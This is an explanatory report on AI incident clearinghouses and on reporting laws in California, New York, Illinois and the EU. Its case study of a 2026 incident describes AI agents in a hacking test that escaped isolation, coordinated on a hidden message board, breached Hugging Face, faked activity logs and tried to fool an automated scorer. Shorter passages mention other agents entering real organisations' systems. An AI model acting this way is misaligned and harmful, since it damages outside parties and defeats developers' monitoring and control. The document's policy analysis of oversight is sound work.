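# Government-run and international clearinghouses for AI incident reports

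## What an AI incident clearinghouse would do

An AI incident clearinghouse receives reports of AI incidents from many sources, checks and analyses them, and passes on what others need to know. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary that people had set for it. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have long had similar reporting systems. Most AI clearinghouses are only proposals, which researchers and legislators have made for national agencies, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test and study advanced AI) and international organisations.

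One argument for an AI incident clearinghouse is that any single party sees little of what happens. A developer has the logs of its own models, a bank knows what a product did to its customers, and a company that an AI agent has broken into may not know whose agent it was. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point to the reporting of collisions between wildlife and aircraft in the United States, where one central system supplies most of the records and at least ten others add to it. Air traffic staff file 7 per cent of those reports and add detail to another 7 per cent that others had already filed.

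### Databases, inboxes and investigators

Some public databases of AI failures already exist. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository take submissions from the public, filter them and publish the result. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that crawls the web for news stories and classifies them. These efforts largely depend on someone making the event public. Wei and Heim find that independent databases lack the backing of industry and government, and often lack the information engineers need to prevent a repeat. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, also considers private efforts under-resourced, and wanted Congress to give the job to the US government's AI safety institute.

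When a law requires a company to notify a regulator of an incident within a set number of days, the notice may go no further. A clearinghouse has to take in such notices and also turn some of them into warnings that other developers can use. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing by direction. Reporting runs one way, typically from industry to an authority, while sharing goes on continuously among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

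An accident investigator examines a few serious cases in depth. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for US transport. It has no power to regulate, and it lets outside experts take part. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a similar independent agency for AI, alongside a reporting system. Keeping the two separate makes sense because a clearinghouse that fully investigated every report would never keep up. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has listed what a full inquiry into an AI agent's misbehaviour would have to establish, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

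### Three streams, and the path of one report

CSET's proposal combines three streams. Public reports come from users, victims, journalists and watchdog groups. Mandatory filings come from companies that a law obliges to report. Voluntary submissions come mostly from people inside the industry, and many proposals would make these confidential, so that the clearinghouse knows who sent the report and the public does not. (With an anonymous report, nobody but the sender knows.)

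Each reporting stream misses incidents. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed some and produced data that nobody could compare. Mandatory reporting is steadier. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' mandatory reports make up 90 per cent of MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. But companies report only what the legal definition covers. Some US data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report the breach even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13 per cent. Few members of the public think of telling the government about problems. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a product problem had gone to the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time and to a government agency 10 per cent of the time. A public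 stream for AI would therefore depend a good deal on companies passing on what their users tell them.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that an agent under test has logged in to an outside website without permission, and she sends in a confidential report. Intake staff confirm her identity and store her name separately from the report. They accept that the report is incomplete. For serious incidents under mandatory reporting, Wei and Heim likewise suggest a short notice soon after discovery, with details to follow.

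The clearinghouse would then triage the report, checking whether the agent is still running, whether the website's owner has already complained, and whether another agency should handle it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this kind of sorting for other hazards. It takes calls at a single point of contact and sends reports of ecological damage to the environmental regulator and railway accidents to the railway regulator. National and international bodies tend to keep cases that are severe, could escalate, or hold lessons for a whole industry, and leave the rest to local or sectoral systems.

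Someone then has to find out what happened, which makes confidentiality harder to keep, because asking the company for its logs tells the company that an employee has talked. If the case is serious enough, the clearinghouse hands it to an investigator. Otherwise its analysts classify the event and compare it with others. Five unauthorised logins in a month by agents from three developers, for example, suggest a common cause that a single login would not. This step is the least developed for AI, where researchers have not agreed on categories or on methods of investigation. Finally, the clearinghouse sends a quick warning to other developers and a fuller notice to the agencies concerned, and publishes a de-identified entry, from which staff have removed whatever would reveal who sent the report or whom it concerns.

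### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident, such as a missing safeguard. Writers on AI have not agreed on how to separate incidents, near misses and hazards. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) requires actual harm for an incident and calls potential danger a hazard. In the wording that beSpacific reprints, the harms that count are those to health, critical infrastructure, legal and human rights, property, communities or the environment. Wei and Heim, by contrast, include near misses among incidents. They use "hazard" only for a flaw in the system itself, which becomes a "situation" once the system interacts with the outside world.

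The choice of definition determines which events a clearinghouse records. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that nobody processed them. The event looks like a hazard at most under the OECD's test, and Wei and Heim would probably call it a near miss. It is plainly an incident under a definition that includes crossed boundaries.

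Near misses are worth recording because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to one. Nobody knows whether AI follows the same pattern, but if it does, a clearinghouse that recorded only harms would miss most of the incidents it could learn from.

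### Seven design dimensions

Wei and Heim compiled a list of 22 industries from 11 articles on safety-critical fields. They kept nine whose reporting systems had good public documentation and took reports from at least two kinds of party: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They derived seven dimensions from the literature on incident reporting, each a design choice that any reporting system involves, and sorted the nine industries' systems by them.

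| Dimension | The choice | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the system is for | Safety learning, or accountability for harm |
| Actors | Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Which kind of event counts | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk materialisation | How far things must have gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
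| Enforcement | What makes people report | Free choice or legal duty |
| Anonymity | Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone, the receiving body only, or nobody |
| Post-reporting actions | What the receiving body does next | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles on AI incident reporting and found that only three covered all seven dimensions on the list; 21 left out anonymity and 18 left out whether reporting would be compulsory. Their comparison included only industries with established reporting systems, so it can show how designs differ but not how much harm reporting prevents. They did no cost-benefit analysis, and all their cases are American.

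Of the seven design choices, the policy goal has the most influence on the others. A system meant for learning from incidents needs candid reports, which usually means keeping them confidential and not punishing the sender, while a system meant for accountability needs names and the possibility of a fine. Wei and Heim report that systems with both goals are rare in practice, and they suggest that a government that wants both may need several single-purpose systems. This is a difficulty for a clearinghouse, which would receive filings that may lead to penalties and, through a separate channel, admissions that must not. The natural solution is to give each stream its own rules and combine the information only after staff have removed the names, though engineers may not trust that separation.

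### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in a closed environment when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do, but nobody had told them to attack a real company.

The first signs had come weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet where the company had disallowed it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI's technical report states that responders traced the activity to the hacking test and the message board, and that on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage, the company opened a security incident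 on 5 July, closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders in charge of that response were unaware of the message board and its significance.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from end to end and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible.

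On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's own alarm went off over activity inside its network that seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

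Outsiders learned the remaining details in stages. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) could still not establish exactly when OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible, or if and when Hugging Face had told the FBI. The earlier warnings became public in August, first in a conference talk and then in the technical report of 26 August.

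METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined quickly. METR also corrected OpenAI's first statement, which said the models broke in to obtain test solutions. It concluded that the agents mainly sought clues to how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it on tasks that many of them had judged impossible.

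METR and OpenAI agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admits that its drafting was influenced by concern that the report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, a pressure that is hard for any investigator who works by invitation to avoid.

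### What each stream would have captured

A record built from public reports would have had an entry by 16 July, before OpenAI had made the connection. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) soon described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The entry would have named the right victim but no developer, and it would probably have given the wrong cause. Hugging Face was then describing an attacker who used either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run, so an analyst would reasonably have filed the case under criminal misuse. The analyst could have corrected the entry by 22 July, when Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, and other reporters covered OpenAI's admission. The public reports would have contained nothing about May or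 June.

A mandatory filing would have named the developer, and the right questions on the form could have revealed the earlier alerts without waiting for the company to volunteer them. Companies can be slow to disclose incidents voluntarily. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. It is doubtful that anyone was required to report the Hugging Face breach, since California officials said it fell below the state's threshold, though OpenAI did notify the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026).

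Fischer and Presta give the general deadlines in US state laws as 72 hours or 15 days. If a law with a 72-hour deadline had covered the security incident of 5 July, a government would have had the report by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. It might have waited until 20 July under a 15-day deadline, a week after the attack had ended.

Filings by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would also miss events that involve no such company. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If the intruder at Hugging Face had been using a downloaded model, as the company at first thought possible, perhaps no frontier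 developer would have known enough to file a report.

The confidential stream offered the best chance of getting word of the message board out of OpenAI in time, but it is also the stream a government could rely on least. The team that noticed the board in late May had about six weeks to report it before the breach, and the on-call staff of 27 June had two weeks. Those on-call staff, however, had looked at the evidence and advised that the test could go on, and people rarely report what they have just decided to tolerate. A near-miss channel would have helped only if engineers were in the habit of reporting odd behaviour before deciding whether it mattered, and if someone at the other end could have read the report and telephoned OpenAI's leadership within days.

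The events of 16 to 20 July are a good case for combining the streams of reports. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, while OpenAI had evidence that agents had broken out of bounds but had not identified a victim. OpenAI had even been in contact with Hugging Face without seeing the link. A clearinghouse with a report from each company might have matched them sooner, if both reports were detailed enough. The link was found on 20 July through matching credentials and an account on an outside service that had appeared in both companies' investigations. If a cautious lawyer had removed such details from the reports, nobody could have matched them.

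## Reports to state agencies in California, New York and Illinois

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour, as Merken and Scarcella explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it decides the incident is material to investors, and every state has a data-breach law. An AI agent can escape from a test without triggering either kind of rule.

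California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state agency. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties in Illinois begin a year later. The reach of each law depends mostly on how it defines a critical safety incident.

### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but the penalty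 clause, which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers.

An event is a critical safety incident if it meets any one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".
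- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall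 in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

### What a report contains and who sees it

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as a police force, within 24 hours, so Cal OES may not be the first agency notified. The developer may amend its report as it learns more.

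The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The statute does not mention the model's name, the cause, or technical traces such as the credentials that linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Cal OES could ask for these, since the four items are a minimum.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that takes confidential reports from both developers and members of the public. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. A company hacked by somebody else's AI agent would be reporting as a member of the public, so Cal OES would not have to review its report.

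Large frontier developers must also use the portal to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. This channel is the most likely to reveal problems before they hurt anyone, because developers' published safety frameworks have to address models that circumvent oversight. But the summaries cover only assessments, so a developer that noticed a strange message board and didn't assess it would have nothing to report through this channel.

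Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, as are whistleblower reports from employees who work on these risks. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The act does not list other AI developers as recipients or require Cal OES to warn them.

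From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, it is uncertain how much the aggregation can hide.

Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated standard complies with California's rules by meeting it, and violates California law if it fails to. This would spare developers some duplicate filing, but because the federal standard need not require any report to California, Cal OES could receive none.

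### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

On 10 August 2026, two Assembly committees questioned Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he said that OpenAI's incident did not meet the SB 53 threshold. A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the law's limits, telling the news site Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company ..." (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Neither official went through the definition clause by clause.

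The clause on model weights does not apply, because the agents did not reach the weights of a frontier model and nobody was injured.

The incident more closely matches the ordinary meaning of "loss of control", a phrase SB 53 does not define. John Lindsay, OpenAI's witness at the hearing, said that the phrase has both technical and legal meanings and that he could not classify the incident while the company was still investigating. Classifying the incident as a loss of control would not have changed the outcome, because this clause also requires death or bodily injury.

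The catastrophic-risk clause fits the agents' conduct even better, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the harm was not large enough. It would be a stretch to argue that lesser harm is enough once such a risk has begun to materialise, because it is hard to see how a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage has materialised when neither has occurred. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that the law left "gaping holes" because it could miss a very significant cyberattack that did less than a billion dollars of damage.

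Deception is the remaining description in the definition, and the only one that requires no harm. Mission Local reported from METR's investigation that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This looks very much like using deceptive techniques to subvert a developer's monitoring, but there are two obstacles to applying the definition.

One is the exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text is narrower, excluding an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The company could argue that a hacking test with the safeguards off invites models to subvert any controls they meet, but the test's stated target was not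 OpenAI's own monitoring.

The other obstacle is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act sets no measure for this and leaves the first judgement to the developer. The developer could plausibly decide that several hundred agents cooperating in an attack on a real company qualifies, or that some stolen credentials fall far short of 50 casualties.

Cal OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the wording did not require it. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI's technical report and METR's findings appeared, so the best public evidence of deception was not yet available. The spokesperson's statement in September suggests the findings did not change the agency's mind.

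Anthropic's incidents fall more clearly outside the law. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the hearing that it had searched about 141,000 test logs after the Hugging Face attack and found three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside evaluator had left internet access open, although the prompt stated that Claude had none. On this account Claude deceived nobody at Anthropic, so even the deception clause would not apply. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages reports about such models but does not require them. The law also did not cover a case from May, reported by Mission Local, in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

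Bauer-Kahan said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether any company was complying now. Guru suggested revisiting the computing threshold because less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress on his record when he said this, but OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also wants the law changed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen the law in August.

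### What Cal OES has disclosed

Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the portal. He answered that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and that OpenAI had not met the threshold, but he gave no number. Earlier in his testimony, he had said that the state knew about the summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosure, not from a reporting obligation. This most likely means that Cal OES had received no incident reports from the large companies by 10 August, though Snow did not confirm that or say whether any internal-use summaries had arrived.

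He said that after the incidents, Cal OES had briefed frontier developers on their duties and planned more meetings. Seven months after the law took effect, the agency was still writing procedures for handling a serious report. Bauer-Kahan thought the state would probably learn more from the companies' own published accounts than from SB 53.

The first official figures could come with the annual report, due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report may contain little if no event has met the definition. California's remaining tasks include making sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

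### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models; Law Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the two laws now share some key definitions. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same scale for a catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that stolen weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore raise much the same difficulties in New York.

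New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reprints a memo in which Hochul described the agreement behind the amendments. Under that agreement, the 72 hours would start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. This protects companies from having to report every false alarm, but it also gives a company more time if it is slow to decide. The 72 hours would not have started in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

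A New York report contains the same four items as a California report, and members of the public can report too, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Large developers also submit summaries of internal-use risk. Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny.

In New York, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Governor Hochul had proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026 as a central authority for digital safety, the National Law Review reported. It can make rules and approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

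In September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported DIGIT's first full-time hire. On 10 November, DIGIT opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January. A week later, the state attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

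### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws. Its core duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026) explains that the 72 hours run from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by putting off a decision, although it can still dispute what was reasonable to believe.

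The developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a reporting channel for developers and the public that is much like California's and also requires reports to include the date, the reasons and a short statement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
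|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| General deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | The developer's determination, in the governor's 2025 memo | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief |

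SB 315 also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The auditor's report must describe whether the company has substantially complied with the act and explain each deviation, and a redacted copy goes to the same two state bodies. The other channels for incident reports depend heavily on a company's own decision that something is reportable. An auditor who reads the logs could find an incident the company left out, although it might be many months old by then. The state's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2029, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

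From 2028, a company covered by all three laws could have to report a single incident to four state offices, with three different deadlines.

### The case for reports from beyond frontier developers

All three laws place the duty to report on the companies that train the largest models. In an October 2026 memo responding to New York's new regulation, Matias and Zhang argued that this approach leaves out much of the risk. By early 2026, they write, developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the agents people downloaded were designed to run in unconstrained environments. A model's training compute is a poor guide to what such an agent can do once someone gives it a browser and a company's accounts. Matias and Zhang want regulators to consider an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting it works in.

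They also want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer of a model to the businesses that deploy it. The developer of a downloadable model may never learn what goes wrong on a customer's machines.

The memo gives several reasons to expect unreliable reports, which would limit the value of collecting more. One is the lack of agreed standards. Another is that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Matias and Zhang say that science has no reliable way to minimise this. They also believe that the RAISE Act itself gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reporting cheaper and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

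DIGIT could probably adopt some of this in its rules, such as a standard format for reports and an easy way for the public to file them. Extending the duty to companies that only deploy models would probably take new legislation, because the act itself sets the computing threshold. That change would also send DIGIT, which announced its first full-time employee in September, far more reports than a handful of frontier developers could.

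## Reports to the EU AI Office and national authorities

Wei and Heim noted that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California's bill had not yet passed. The EU's rules are part of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. The act has two reporting channels, and a company's product determines which one it must use.

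Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Their providers report to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and their providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules on such models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the definition of systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The act presumes a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

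### What counts as a serious incident

Both articles require reports of "serious incidents", which Article 3(49) defines. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, the term covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, even indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious damage to someone's health;
- serious disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, if it is irreversible;
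- a breach of duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
- serious damage to property or to the environment.

This is a much lower threshold than California's 50 casualties or $1 billion. A system that badly injured one patient would meet it, and a recruitment tool that unlawfully rejected women might too. But the list omits near misses and has no counterpart to California's clause on models that deceive their developers.

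DLA Piper reports that companies have criticised the definition because the act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. *AI Act Incident Notification*, a 2024 analysis, questioned whether anyone could apply the threshold uniformly, since the provider that files the report also judges how serious the incident was.

The act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists accountability and early warning among the purposes of reporting, the latter so that authorities can spot harmful patterns across systems. It also gives criteria for the vaguer harms. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing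 (2025), the criteria for property damage include how significant the property was and how permanent the damage is, while environmental harm means irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. The draft covers only high-risk systems, so developers of general-purpose models cannot safely rely on it.

### The national channel

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The last term roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Where applicable, the period starts when the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware, which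 matters if a hospital notices a fault before the software company does.

The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the incident's causes.

The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the national bodies that protect those rights. It must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted on it. It does so under the EU's general rules for dangerous products, which use a rapid alert system that connects the member states and the Commission.

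In principle, the Commission would hold a central record of serious incidents involving high-risk AI, but the record would have gaps. Under Article 73, providers already subject to equivalent reporting rules, such as medical-device makers, report only infringements of fundamental rights. If an AI diagnostic device injured a patient, the report would go through the EU's medical-device system, and the Commission's AI staff might not see it. Some other reports go directly to the AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly when one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it.

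None of this is likely to produce many reports before the end of 2027, because in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that technical standards and national arrangements for governance and for checking products were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

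Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the EU did not postpone it. But it binds only the providers of high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the provisions that classify a system as high-risk. The duty to report presumably begins when those provisions apply, although this is not explicit in the amended text.

### The AI Office channel

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires providers to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, quotes the clause in full.

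The article sets no deadline in days. Specific time limits come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted in a process run by the Commission. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to the limits in the right-hand column below.

| What happened | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
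| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the deadline for the first report is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials on 20 July 2026, so its first report was due by 25 July. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must identify the model and the chain of events, and eventually include an analysis of the root cause. An analyst could learn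 far more from these reports than from the four items on California's form.

The Code also gives developers a reason to watch for near misses, a term that does not appear in the act. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that developers draw on near misses when they identify systemic risks, and that near misses can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update the report on a model. The Code suggests monitoring software repositories and public forums, where two of OpenAI's other incidents took place. However, developers need not report a near miss when it happens, so the AI Office may learn of it late or not at all.

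Developers worry that filing a report will be seen as admitting wrongdoing. The Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and act legal notes that the Commission takes the same position in its published template for these reports. This offers some reassurance, but the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules, and the statement does not stop it from opening a case based on a report.

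### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

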